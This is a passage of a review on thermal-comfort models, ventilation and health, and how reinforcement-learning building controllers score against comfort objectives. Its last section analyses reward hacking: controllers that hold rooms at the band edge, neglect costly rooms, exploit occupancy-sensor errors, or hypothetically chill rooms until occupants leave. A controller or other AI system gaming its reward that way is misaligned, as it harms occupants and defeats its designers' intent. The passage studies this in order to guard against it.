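Fanger began with the body's heat balance, which Itard and Bluyssen (2004), in *Fundamental Aspects of Thermal Comfort*, set out step by step. Someone typing at a desk produces about 70 watts of heat per square metre of skin. Part of it leaves as moisture through the skin and part in the breath, and the rest passes through the clothes to the air and the surrounding surfaces. In climate chambers, comfortable people had a skin temperature near 34 °C and sweated by an amount that depended on their activity. Fanger calculated how much heat a body in that state would lose in a given room. If the loss equals the heat it produces, the model predicts a neutral vote. Otherwise the difference *L*, in watts per square metre, gives

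PMV = (0.303 × exp(−0.036 × *M*) + 0.028) × *L*

where *M* is the body's heat production. For the typist, the bracket comes to about 0.053, so a surplus of 19 watts per square metre moves the predicted vote from neutral to "slightly warm".

The votes behind this scale came mostly from young people. Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink (2021) report in *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area* that the equation for seated people rests mainly on American experiments with 720 subjects, which Fanger repeated with 128 college-age and 128 elderly Danes. The subjects wore specified clothing and did specified tasks in constant conditions. But engineers now want a method for all kinds of people in any building and climate, as van Hoof (2008) points out in *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort*.

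PMV predicts the average vote of a large group, but the standards also allow its use for a room with one occupant. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025), in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, want the standards to state how large a group must be for the model to apply.

### Tests against votes in real buildings

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test. It used the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which pools more than 50 field studies from around the world. Of the database's 107,583 records, 56,771 contained both a person's vote and the PMV for the same conditions. PMV fell in the same category as the vote 34% of the time, and its average error was one point on the seven-point scale.

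About 41% of the occupants' votes were "neutral", so a model that predicted "neutral" for everyone would have been right more often than PMV. Its errors were largest on the cold side. Its predictions of "neutral" were right 43% of the time, "cool" 11% and "cold" 7%. Random guessing among the seven categories would be right 14% of the time. More than half the people in rooms that PMV rated as cool or cold voted neutral or warmer.

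Since Fanger designed PMV for groups, the average vote is a fairer test. When Cheung and colleagues grouped the votes by prediction, they found that

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

The table applies this line and compares PPD with the share of people who called their conditions unacceptable. The last column is approximate and comes from subtracting the reported errors from the PPD formula's values.

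| Predicted vote | Average actual vote | Predicted dissatisfied (PPD) | Called conditions unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (cold) | −1.1 | 99% | 27% |
| −2 (cool) | −0.7 | 77% | 24% |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.2 | 5% | 23% |
| +2 (warm) | 1.0 | 77% | 30% |
| +3 (hot) | 1.4 | 99% | 66% |

People objected about as often in rooms with a neutral PMV as in rooms with a cool one. A controller that penalizes PPD above 10% would therefore use a lot of energy to warm the cool rooms, with little sign that fewer people would object. It would also do nothing for the quarter of people in neutral rooms who were unhappy.

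Most of the error in the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) came from the predicted mean vote (PMV). When Cheung and colleagues put people's actual votes into the PPD formula, the result was within eight percentage points of the observed share who found conditions unacceptable, for votes from "slightly cool" to "slightly warm". Finding conditions unacceptable is also not quite the same as being dissatisfied with them, so some gap would remain even with a perfect model.

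Poor inputs could explain part of the result. If researchers misjudge people's clothing or activity, the most extreme predictions will often be the ones with the largest errors, and the actual votes will be closer to neutral. Cheung and colleagues could not separate errors in the formula from errors in its inputs. Even if the inputs were at fault, the predictions would be no more reliable in a building controller, because its inputs are usually worse than those a researcher collects on site with instruments and a questionnaire.

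Tartarini and Schiavon later found that the ISO and ASHRAE versions of PMV were each right about a third of the time, but they used the same database, so this does not independently confirm the earlier result. Their more useful finding is that 68% of the people who felt "slightly warm" wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt "slightly cool" wanted to be warmer, though researchers commonly count both votes as comfortable.

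A controller's reported success can depend on which votes researchers count as comfortable. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) describes a trial of three ways to combine individual predictions into one predicted mean vote (PMV) for a group. Between 87% and 98% of occupants' votes were within one point of neutral, but only 53–60% were neutral.

In independent work from China, Du, Lian and colleagues (2022) tested PMV on a database of 41,977 records in *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*. PMV was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling. Changing how the model calculates evaporation from the skin may improve its accuracy. *Predicted mean vote with skin wettedness* reports a 64% improvement in overall accuracy on the ASHRAE database after such a change.

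### Differences between people

In 2015 Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt argued in *Nature Climate Change* that standard metabolic rates describe an average man and may overstate women's heat production by up to 35%. Offices designed using those rates would then be too cold for many women. ASHRAE replied that the experiments behind its standard included as many women as men, and that both preferred the same temperature when they wore the same clothes and did the same work. *Thermal Comfort*, an introductory booklet on measuring indoor conditions, also reports that the chamber experiments found no differences by sex, age or national origin, although individuals differed.

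The reply is a strong defence of the formula. Fanger fitted the scale to the votes of both sexes, so the fit may already make up for an error in the assumed metabolic rate. But people in an office, unlike those in a chamber, choose their own clothes. If the women dress more lightly than the men, they will tend to be colder at the same setpoint, whatever their metabolism.

People from different climates could agree on the best temperature and still differ in how much they mind missing it. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a chapter of its handbook, says that people from very different climates choose similar temperatures when clothing, activity, humidity and air movement are similar. In the field data, however, the share of people in tropical, arid and continental climates who called feeling cold unacceptable was 55 to 68 percentage points lower than the PPD formula predicts, and people there objected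 least when they felt slightly cool. A controller that trades comfort against energy needs to know both which temperature people prefer and how well they tolerate departures from it.

The international standard now gives less guidance on such differences. ISO removed the text on adaptation and diversity from the 2025 edition and refers users to separate documents, including one for people with physical disabilities.

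### Getting used to the weather

The adaptive model, in which the neutral temperature follows the weather, has good support as a description of averages. Its ASHRAE version is based on measurements in hundreds of buildings around the world. Itard and Bluyssen cite field research in which people who could open their windows accepted a much wider range of conditions than people in fully air-conditioned buildings.

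If PMV fails because it ignores adaptation, it should do worst where people have the most freedom to adapt. The Chinese data fit this, with accuracy nine percentage points lower in buildings without heating or cooling. In the ASHRAE database, accuracy was almost the same in naturally ventilated buildings (34%) as in air-conditioned ones (35%), but PMV overestimated differences in warmth more in the naturally ventilated buildings. When predicted warmth rose by one point, occupants' actual votes rose by 0.37 points with natural ventilation and 0.53 with air conditioning. Accuracy was lowest in homes, at 25%, possibly because people there have more ways to make themselves comfortable.

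Humphreys and Nicol, cited by Cheung and colleagues, suggested that PMV only looks more accurate in air-conditioned buildings because temperatures there vary less. Du and colleagues tested three versions of PMV that correct for adaptation and found that accuracy improved by no more than 5%, so adaptation, at least as those corrections represent it, explains few of the errors.

This evidence supports letting a controller vary the indoor temperature with the seasons where people can open windows and choose their clothing, but not in a sealed office with a dress code.

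### What the wall sensor misses

PMV is most sensitive to inputs that a controller usually has to assume. Gauthier and Shipworth, in *Predictive Thermal Comfort Model*, found that metabolic rate has the most influence. *Sensitivity analysis for the PMV thermal comfort model* identifies clothing and metabolic rate as the two most influential inputs. Clothing is also among the hardest inputs to estimate in the field, according to Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum (2021) in *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation*.

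The January office shows how much this matters. Suppose the air and surfaces are at 22 °C, the humidity is 50% and the air moves at 0.1 m/s. Engineers measure clothing in clo (a business suit is 1.0, light trousers with a long-sleeved shirt about 0.5) and activity in met (sitting is 1.0, typing 1.2). The usual comfort range is a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5. The table gives the ISO formula's results for six cases.

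| Clothing | Activity | Surfaces | PMV | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 clo | Typing | 22 °C | +0.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 clo | Typing | 22 °C | −0.4 | Yes |
| 0.5 clo | Typing | 22 °C | −0.8 | No |
| 1.0 clo | Sitting | 22 °C | −0.3 | Yes |
| 1.0 clo | Typing | 18 °C | −0.3 | Yes |
| 0.7 clo | Sitting | 22 °C | −0.9 | No |

Changing the assumed clothing from a suit to a shirt and light trousers moves the comfort score from nearly neutral to well outside the limit, even though the room is the same. Smaller errors also add up. Wearing slightly lighter clothes or sitting still would each leave a person within the limit, but together they give a score of −0.9, which is outside it.

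The effect on energy use is just as large. A controller that heats the office only until PMV reaches −0.5 would keep it at about 19 °C if its designer assumed occupants wore suits, and at about 23 °C if they were assumed to wear shirts. Keeping Mozer's house that much warmer would take another 3 kW of heat.

Assumptions like these can also change a controller's score. *ThermoLLM* (2026) compares a controller that uses a language model with others by the share of occupied time that PMV is outside ±0.5. In Chicago in January, the rule-based controller's average PMV was −0.479, just inside the limit. In the office example, assuming 0.1 clo more clothing would raise PMV by about 0.15, and a shift of that size could bring many of the rule-based controller's violations within the limit. A wider limit could have the same effect. An earlier study used ±0.7 and reported fewer violations.

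Even a perfectly accurate wall thermometer measures the air temperature in only one place, so it cannot detect the effects of cold surfaces or differences within a room. Itard and Bluyssen calculate that in a badly insulated building with surfaces averaging 10 °C, the air would have to be at 30 °C for a seated person in office clothes to feel comfortable. Air temperature also varies with height, and when it is 5 K warmer at the head than at the feet, almost 30% of people are dissatisfied even if they feel neither warm nor cool overall. In the group PMV trial, a participant near the air outlet felt warmer than another with the same clothing and activity.

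### When a group average is good enough

The best argument for PMV is that a shared zone has only one temperature, so errors about individuals matter less than an error about the average. That average error was small in the ASHRAE database when PMV predicted a neutral vote, with the actual average within a quarter of a point of the prediction.

PMV predicts the average vote better in a lecture hall than in a small office, because individual votes in the database have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Even if PMV were exactly right for a very large group, the average vote of 100 people would typically differ from it by about 0.1. The average vote of four people would typically differ by about 0.6, which is more than the distance from neutral to the comfort limit. In a room for four, it makes more sense to ask the occupants how they feel, or to fit personal comfort models if they vote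 often enough.

The evidence therefore supports using PMV to choose the middle of a temperature band for a large group, if the designer knows roughly what people wear and how warm the surfaces are. It doesn't support a reward that grows with PMV or PPD. Tartarini and Schiavon recommend using PMV only between −0.5 and +0.5, because values outside that range show whether people feel warm or cold but not how strongly. A controller that optimises the difference between −1 and −2 is pursuing a change that occupants' votes barely reflect.

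A simple temperature band predicts what occupants feel about as well as PMV does. Cheung and colleagues built a model that used only air temperature, with cut-offs chosen by engineering judgement, and it was right 35% of the time, slightly more often than PMV. A version with cut-offs fitted to the data reached 43% by calling everything from 18 to 30 °C neutral. That is barely better than predicting "neutral" for everyone, and it is not evidence that 18 °C is comfortable.

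A temperature band is easier to check than predicted mean vote (PMV), but a good score shows only that the controller kept temperatures within the band. To learn whether occupants were comfortable, someone has to ask them. Tartarini and Schiavon recommend asking whether people would prefer to be warmer, cooler or neither, since a vote of "slightly warm" doesn't show whether the person wants a change.

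## Air quality and health effects that the objective leaves out

Occupants can say whether they want to be warmer or cooler, but they can be content in air that makes them ill. Engineers had evidence of this long before learned controllers existed, from American offices and barracks that took in less outdoor air to save energy.

### How a minimum became the target

In 1973 ASHRAE, the engineering society that also publishes the American comfort standard, issued Standard 62 on ventilation. It gave a minimum and a higher recommended rate for each of 140 space uses. Janssen, in *Ventilation for acceptable indoor air quality* (1989), puts the lowest minimum at 2.5 litres of outdoor air per second (L/s) per person. For most spaces without strong sources of pollution, the recommended rate was 3.5–5 L/s.

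After the 1973 oil embargo began, designers made buildings more airtight and brought in less outdoor air to save energy, according to *The sick building syndrome*. In 1975, the first ASHRAE energy standard for buildings recommended using the minimum rates from ASHRAE's ventilation standard. When ASHRAE reviewed the ventilation standard in 1978, its committee found no data showing that 2.5 L/s per person was too little where nobody smoked, and the 1981 edition kept that rate for non-smoking spaces.

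More than 20% of people who walked into a room ventilated at 2.5 L/s per person noticed unpleasant body odour, and satisfying visitors required 7.5 L/s per person. At four US Army training centres, respiratory infections were at least 45% more common among recruits in new energy-efficient barracks than among those in older ones. Ventilation in the new barracks supplied 17 L/s per recruit, but only 5% of that air came from outdoors, compared with up to 40% in the older barracks.

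In 1989 ASHRAE raised the minimum ventilation rate to 7.5 L/s. A simulation of an office in 13 North American cities suggested that even an increase from 2.5 to 10 L/s would add less than 5% to energy costs. ASHRAE (1989) still acknowledged in the new standard that good air and low energy use "appear to imply a compromise".

People stop noticing a smell after a while, so occupants could not have corrected the old ventilation rate by voting. According to *Rationale for Ventilation Rate Requirements in ASHRAE Standard 62-1999* (2000), 80% of people already in a room are satisfied with its body odour at 2.5 L/s. A controller that learned only from the votes of people at their desks might therefore settle on 2.5 L/s, the rate that ASHRAE abandoned.

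### What low ventilation does to people

Sick building syndrome refers to headaches, tiredness and irritated eyes, noses or throats that people get in a particular building, without an identified illness. Berkeley Lab's *Ventilation Rates and Sick Building Syndrome Symptoms* cites a review in which 20 of 27 studies found at least one kind of symptom to be significantly more common in buildings with less ventilation. *Ventilation Rates and Health* (Persily, Sundell and Levin, 2010) reports that symptoms in offices become less common as ventilation rises to about 25 L/s per person. More limited data link low ventilation rates to respiratory infections, asthma symptoms and short-term sick leave.

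The size of ventilation's effect on symptoms is uncertain. *Quantification of the association of ventilation rates with sick building syndrome symptoms* estimates that symptoms become about 23% more common when ventilation falls from 10 to 5 L/s per person, with a range of 12–32%. Berkeley Lab's curve is based on eight studies with 43 data points. Most of the research compares different buildings, and a poorly ventilated building may also have older carpets or dirtier filters that contribute to symptoms.

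Experiments avoid that problem, but they find weaker effects. For *The effect of varying levels of outdoor-air-supply* (1993), researchers varied the outdoor air supply in four office buildings between about 9 and 24 L/s per person, a week at a time and in random order. The workers didn't know about the changes, and neither their symptoms nor their ratings of the office changed. The trial's researchers, Menzies, Tamblyn and colleagues, noted growing calls for a minimum of 24 L/s in *The Effect of Varying Levels of Outdoor Ventilation*. They saw little or no scientific support for blaming sick building syndrome on too little outdoor air.

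However, even the lower rate in that trial was nearly four times the old minimum. Later chamber experiments tested rates as low as 1.8–2.6 L/s. In one, people had more headaches and fatigue and found it harder to think clearly, although only some of the differences were significant. Another found small increases in fatigue, and a third found no increase in symptoms. These experiments lasted a few hours in rooms with few sources of pollution other than people, so they provide little evidence about the effects of spending months in an office full of new furniture.

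The cause is also unknown, since Persily and colleagues found no clear evidence that any particular pollutant is responsible. The evidence justifies a minimum ventilation rate well above 2.5 L/s, but it is too imprecise to estimate the benefit of each additional litre per second.

### What a controller saves by closing the damper

Many large buildings mix outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, and dampers set the proportions. In the equations that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, the temperature of the mixture is

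*T*mixed = *x* × *T*outdoor + (1 − *x*) × *T*return

where *x* is the share of outdoor air. In winter, a larger *x* makes the mixture colder, and the heating coil has to make up the difference. The heat needed to warm 10 L/s of outdoor air by 20 K, roughly one office worker's supply on a freezing day, is

0.010 m³/s × 1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/(kg·K) × 20 K ≈ 240 W

For 20 people that comes to 4.8 kW. Suppose electric heaters supply it and the controller uses Sinergym's old default reward, which has terms only for power and temperature. Closing the damper then improves the reward by 0.5 × 0.0001 × 4,800 = 0.24 per step, as much as removing about half a degree of discomfort. No penalty offsets this gain, because stale air at 21 °C scores the same as fresh air at 21 °C. A heat pump or a device that recovers heat from exhaust air would reduce the gain, but closing the damper would still improve the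 reward.

The incentive is similar in very hot weather. It reverses on a cool day when the building needs cooling, because outdoor air then reduces the chiller's load. A controller with this reward would give people plenty of fresh air in April and very little in January.

Rewards that leave out air quality are common. The learner in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) sets the ventilation intensity, but its reward covers only energy and temperature. The researchers limited the intensity to between 0.3 and 0.5, and only the lower limit keeps the learner from reducing ventilation further. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses weights of 0.4 for energy cost, 0.4 for carbon emissions and 0.2 for comfort. It reports a controller with "zero comfort violations", which means only that occupied zones stayed within their temperature limits. Leaving air quality out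 of the reward does no harm if separate equipment guarantees fresh air. Reviewers should therefore check whether a controller can change the flow of outdoor air, directly or through the fans.

### Carbon dioxide as a stand-in for fresh air

The usual way to bring air quality into a controller is to measure carbon dioxide (CO2). People breathe it out, and outdoor air dilutes it. Once the level in a room has settled,

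indoor CO2 − outdoor CO2 = *G* / *V*

where *G* is the CO2 that each person produces and *V* is the outdoor air per person. An adult doing office work produces about 0.005 L/s. With 10 L/s of outdoor air, the room settles at about 500 parts per million (ppm) above the outdoor level, and with 2.5 L/s at about 2,000 ppm above it.

Many controllers limit indoor CO2 to 1,000 ppm. ASHRAE (2025), in its position document on indoor carbon dioxide, traces this figure to the perception of body odour and equates it with about 8 L/s of outdoor air per person. ASHRAE included the limit in its 1989 standard but later removed it because people misinterpreted it. Its current ventilation requirements correspond to about 1,000 ppm in offices and more than 2,500 ppm in conference rooms. A fixed limit also becomes stricter as outdoor CO2 rises. The outdoor level was 317 ppm in 1960 and 426 ppm in 2024, so by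 the formula above, staying below 1,000 ppm now takes about 19% more outdoor air than in 1960.

ASHRAE's position is that CO2 is useful to people who understand its limits but is not an overall indicator of air quality. It misses several things that matter for health:

- **Emissions from materials.** Carpets, paint and furniture give off vapours whether or not anyone is there. A controller that follows CO2 would leave the January office unventilated all night, since nobody is breathing in it, and the first people to arrive would breathe what had built up. Janssen notes that ventilation for such pollutants has to start before people arrive.
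- **Particles.** Smoke and traffic pollution enter with the outdoor air, so more ventilation can lower CO2 while making the air dirtier.
- **Infection.** Filters remove particles that carry viruses but leave CO2 unchanged, and for this reason ASHRAE advises against using CO2 as a direct indicator of infection risk. In a half-empty office, a CO2-based system also reduces the outdoor air, which can increase the risk from one infectious colleague.

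Researchers also disagree about whether CO2 itself does harm at ordinary indoor levels. Six studies linked levels around 1,000 ppm to poorer performance on mental tasks, one had ambiguous results, and others found no effect. ASHRAE considers this evidence too inconsistent to justify changing its standards.

Meeting a ventilation standard doesn't guarantee healthy air. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* notes that the main standards address mostly odour and perceived air quality. *Reducing burden of disease from residential indoor air exposures in Europe* adds that comfort does not fully reflect risks such as asthma, heart disease and lung cancer.

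### Damp, cold and heat

Lowering the temperature at night and closing the damper can also make a building damp. Air at 21 °C and 50% relative humidity reaches about 68% when it cools to 16 °C, even without added moisture. Against a poorly insulated corner at 13 °C it reaches about 83%, and mould can grow on surfaces that stay above roughly 80%. An objective based only on a temperature band doesn't account for humidity. Ziadi and colleagues left humidity out of their reward because their testbed lacked the sensor inputs.

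World Health Organization guidelines from 2009 link damp and mouldy buildings to respiratory symptoms, infections and worse asthma. The guidelines set no numerical limit for mould because the evidence couldn't support one, and advise preventing persistent damp instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency suggests keeping indoor humidity below 60%. Persily and colleagues cite a study of children in a Nordic climate that found fewer allergic symptoms in homes with more than half an air change per hour.

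The WHO's 2018 housing guidelines recommend an indoor temperature of at least 18 °C in cold weather, and possibly higher for older people, children and people with chronic illnesses. The evidence that cold homes are dangerous is stronger than the evidence for this exact figure. A 2014 review for Public Health England found little strong evidence for any precise threshold, but judged that 18 °C posed minimal risk to a suitably dressed person sitting still.

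The WHO gives no equivalent number for heat. British Columbia's coroners counted 619 heat-related deaths from the 2021 heatwave, 98% of them indoors and most among people aged 70 or over. The province's building code now requires new homes to have at least one living space designed to stay at or below 26 °C.

Several controllers described so far could break these limits while working as designed. The fixed rule in the occupied test house allowed setpoints down to 17 °C. In the Brussels house, 15 °C counts as no discomfort whenever the family is scheduled to be out, which would be dangerous for a grandparent who stayed at home. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, the controller may choose heating setpoints as low as 10 °C and cooling setpoints as high as 35 °C. Older people often notice cold and heat late, so they may not vote or override the controller in time.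 A health limit therefore has to apply whenever someone might be in the building, even if the comfort band allows more extreme temperatures.

### How often learned controllers count air quality

A survey of two Norwegian buildings, cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, suggests that occupants care about air quality at least as much as temperature. Poor air quality scored 9 out of 10 for its effect on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature scored 8.

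In *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality*, Otoo, Lu and colleagues reviewed 143 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and summarised the results of 33. Only nine of those summaries include an air-quality result, including five of the 17 on reinforcement learning. One more mentions predicting air quality. Eight of the nine results are for CO2, and the other is an estimate of infection risk in lifts. The reviewers selected the 33 as key studies, and their search terms included indoor environmental quality, so the share in the whole field may well be lower.

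Otoo and colleagues report that several studies cut energy use by more than 50% "while maintaining excellent IEQ" (indoor environmental quality). If a controller was scored only on temperature, that description is not evidence of good air quality.

### A penalty or a floor

A designer who wants to protect air quality can add CO2 to the objective or set a ventilation minimum that the controller cannot change. Otoo and colleagues describe a study by Boutahri and Tilioua in which a learned controller for a house in Morocco was designed to reduce energy use, discomfort and CO2 together. Energy use fell by 26.3%, discomfort from 6.38 to 1.38 Kh per zone, and the CO2 result improved by 48%. But an average improvement doesn't show whether the air stayed acceptable on the coldest days, when fresh air takes the most energy to heat.

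A calculation for an office with 20 people shows why those days matter. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the objective treats each ppm of CO2 above 1,000 as equal to 5 W of heating. The table gives the ventilation that minimises heating plus the CO2 penalty, calculated with the CO2 formula above.

| Outdoor temperature | Outdoor air per person | Indoor CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 8.7 L/s | 1,000 ppm |
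| 0 °C | 7.2 L/s | 1,120 ppm |
| −10 °C | 5.9 L/s | 1,280 ppm |

Holding 1,000 ppm at −10 °C would require a penalty of about 11 W per ppm, more than twice as high. The designer has to set the penalty for the coldest day the building will face, or accept staler air whenever the weather is colder than expected.

*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) enforces a CO2 limit outside the learner's reward, which covers only temperature. The learner selects an airflow, a separate rule calculates how much fresh air the occupants need to stay below the limit, and the system delivers whichever flow is larger. With 20 people and a limit of 1,000 ppm, the rule requires about 174 L/s, so the room gets that much even if the learner selects 100 L/s, whatever the outdoor temperature. The simulation then adjusts the supply temperature so that the additional air doesn't overcool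 the room. Because the reward leaves out energy, the study demonstrates the mechanism but not how much energy it uses.

A ventilation minimum like this has to apply to outdoor air, but the rule compares the required fresh air with the learner's total airflow. That works if all the supply air comes from outside. In a building that recirculates air, a fan could deliver far more than the required flow but hardly any fresh air, as in the Army barracks, where less than 1 L/s of the 17 L/s supplied per recruit came from outdoors. The rule also depends on a correct count of the people in the room. Because it accounts only for their CO2, a fixed amount of ventilation must be added for emissions from materials.

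With those corrections, a minimum ventilation rate suits the evidence better than a penalty does. Researchers can defend a minimum from what they know about odour, infections and symptoms, but they cannot yet say how many watts saved would justify slightly staler air. A fixed minimum is less flexible because it brings in outdoor air even when there is wildfire smoke outside, so the building needs good filters and an operator who can temporarily reduce the intake.

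## How optimisers exploit gaps in the comfort objective

A controller closes the damper in January because its reward has no term for stale air. Rewards that do include comfort can have smaller gaps, such as a range of temperatures that carries no penalty or a room that hardly affects the total. An RL agent can exploit these gaps because it maximises the reward exactly as written, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out. A thermostat set to 22 °C doesn't exploit them because it doesn't optimise a reward.

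### When a fault becomes reward hacking

Computer scientists call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy objective with the true one and call the pair "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, for which

*J*proxy(A) > *J*proxy(B) and *J*true(A) < *J*true(B)

where *J* is the total reward that a policy can expect. In their example, a person wants three rooms cleaned but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot then scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the reverse.

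Nearly every comfort objective is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if policies may act at random, the only exceptions are a constant objective and one that ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. They call their definition conservative because an objective counts as hackable if a bad swap exists, even if training would not lead to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that is easier to apply, under which hacking has occurred if the optimised policy does worse on the true objective than some base policy. In a building, the obvious base policy is the existing thermostat.

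Occupants can also end up cold without reward hacking. When the best plan for the Brussels house was to leave the heating off, the objective recorded all the discomfort but gave it too little weight. A faulty measure records the wrong amount of discomfort, as PMV often does, but this may do no harm if the controller can't exploit the error. In reward hacking, the policy's score improves because of the error.

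*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) similarly distinguishes wrong weights from measures that use the wrong quantity and measures that cover only part of what matters. In its experiments on several simulated tasks, five of nine flawed rewards led to worse results on the true objective.

A controller's behaviour alone may not show whether its objective is flawed or it was poorly trained. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which an agent on a grid learns to jump into a pit. Jumping is the best policy when the pit's reward is 20, but a poorly trained agent also jumps when the reward is 5 and jumping is no longer the best policy. The exercise's designers at first mistook the poorly trained agent's jumping for reward hacking.

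### Living at the edge of the band

The most common gap is the comfort band. In the reward that Ziadi and colleagues used, the penalty is zero from 20 to 26 °C. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the building gets no warmth from people, equipment or the sun. Holding 20 °C instead of 22 °C then saves 2/22, or about 9%, of the heating energy, with no recorded discomfort. If people and sunlight supply six of those degrees, the heating has to supply 14 degrees instead of 16, and the saving rises to 12.5%.

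In *Towards Optimal District Heating Temperature Control in China with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Le Coz, Nabil and Courtot (2020) tested learned controllers in a simulated block with eleven heated flats. When they added an energy cost to the reward, the controllers held the average indoor temperature at the lowest possible level. The researchers pointed out that an operator could do the same by lowering the ordinary controller's target.

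The learned controllers' reward left out energy and penalised only the distance from 18 °C, the target temperature in the tests. They still used about 2% less energy than a well-tuned conventional controller, while keeping the flats slightly closer to the target. This saving came from better control. Lowering the target to 17 °C at night raised one controller's saving to 6.6%, but at least part of that saving came from keeping the flats cooler.

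Whether staying at the edge counts as hacking depends on what the designer meant by the band. If 20 °C is as good as 22 °C for the people in the room, the controller is doing what it should. But the designer may have meant the band as a tolerance around a setpoint, expecting the room to stay near the middle most of the time and dip to 20 °C only occasionally. In that case, a controller that holds the room at 20 °C all winter stays within the band but doesn't do what the designer intended.

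A flat comfort band can still leave rooms warmer than before. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, the penalty is |*T* − 18| + |24 − *T*|, which equals 6 everywhere between 18 and 24 °C, so warming a building beyond 18 °C doesn't reduce it. The learner still made simulated buildings warmer by an average of 2.4 °C in London, 1.1 °C in New York and 2.6 °C in Beijing. The default controls had switched on the heating only at about 17 °C in London and 12 °C in the other two cities.

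Designers can remove the flat range by penalising the squared distance from a target. *Building2Building* (2026), a large set of simulated buildings for testing learned controllers, does this. The controller will still settle slightly to the side of the target that uses less energy, as it does with Mozer's squared penalty.

### Discomfort that counts only past a threshold

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, trained controllers for a simulated five-zone building to cope with extreme weather. Their comfort penalty uses PPD, but only when it exceeds 20. They took that threshold from the American comfort standard. With their constants, the reward at each step is

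−0.00005 × *P* − 0.05 × PPD, if PPD is above 20 and someone is present

and −0.00005 × *P* otherwise, where *P* is power in watts. One percentage point of PPD therefore counts as much as 1 kW, but the first 20 points are free until the room crosses the threshold, when all of them count at once.

The table shows the effect in an occupied room, again assuming that 22.5 °C is neutral and that each degree changes the predicted vote by a third of a point.

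| Temperature | Predicted dissatisfied | Penalty, as equivalent power |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 °C | 5% | 0 |
| 21.0 °C | 10% | 0 |
| 20.1 °C | 18% | 0 |
| 19.8 °C | 22% | 22 kW |
| 19.0 °C | 34% | 34 kW |

Cooling the room from 22.5 to 20.1 °C more than triples the predicted number of dissatisfied people without changing the comfort penalty. Cooling it by another 0.3 °C adds as large a penalty as using 22 kW of power. Under this objective, the best policy in cold weather is therefore to keep the room just above the temperature at which the penalty rises, with a small margin for errors.

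Jang and colleagues report that their method produced 15% fewer days with comfort violations than the best ordinary learner. They counted a violation when PPD was above 20%, the same threshold as in the reward. This is good evidence that the controller avoided severe discomfort, but a rise in PPD from 6% to 19% would not have counted as a violation.

### Empty rooms, according to the sensor

The same reward does not penalise discomfort when the building is empty, which is sensible because nobody benefits from heating an empty office. Jang and colleagues gave their rule-based controller a similar rule to make the comparison fair. In a simulation, the occupancy count is exact.

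In a real building, a motion sensor may miss someone who is reading. If it misses people at random a fifth of the time, the expected penalty is a fifth smaller, which has roughly the same effect as a slightly lower comfort weight. A regular pattern of errors is worse. If the sensor reports an empty room after 20 minutes without movement, and one person spends every afternoon there on long calls, a controller that receives the time of day can learn that cold afternoons carry almost no penalty and let the room cool. Timetables cause the same problem, as they did for the cleaner in the January office.

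A controller that continues to learn in an occupied building could also learn to make a room so cold that people leave, because the penalty stops when the occupancy count falls to zero. It can't learn this in a simulator with a fixed timetable, where the occupants stay however cold they are. Skalse and colleagues would class this policy with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward.

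### One bad room in a good average

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), which simulates a seven-zone office, and *ADAPT* (2026) both base their comfort penalties on mean PPD. If six zones have a PPD of 6% and the seventh has 60%, the mean is about 14%, the same as if the whole office were slightly cool.

A reward that averages comfort across rooms can lead a controller to neglect a room that takes more energy to heat. Suppose the reward for a seven-room building averages how many degrees each room is below the comfort band, and is weighted so that one degree in one room counts as much as 0.2 kW of heating. Six of the rooms need 0.1 kW for each degree of warmth, but the seventh, a corner room with large windows, needs 0.3 kW. The controller scores best by heating the six rooms to the lower edge of the band and leaving the corner room unheated.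 If that room settles 7 °C below the band, the average deviation is 1 °C, which looks acceptable in a report for the whole building.

Squaring the errors before averaging them, as *Building2Building* does, gives more protection to a room with a large error. One room that is 7 °C too cold would then score seven times worse than seven rooms that are each 1 °C too cold. Averaging over people instead of rooms would give a crowded room more weight, but someone who works alone even less.

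However, neglected rooms are not always a result of hacking. Ziadi and colleagues attributed the problem in the crowded Zone 6 to unanticipated body heat, which suggests poor prediction more than a policy that exploited an objective summed over zones.

### Comfort terms that read the wrong temperature

In May 2026, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, proposed replacing makeshift comfort penalties with PMV, calculated to the ISO standard. They tested the idea on five simulated homes in CityLearn. The version they used did not provide indoor air temperatures, so they calculated PMV from the outdoor temperature, as they disclose in their limitations section.

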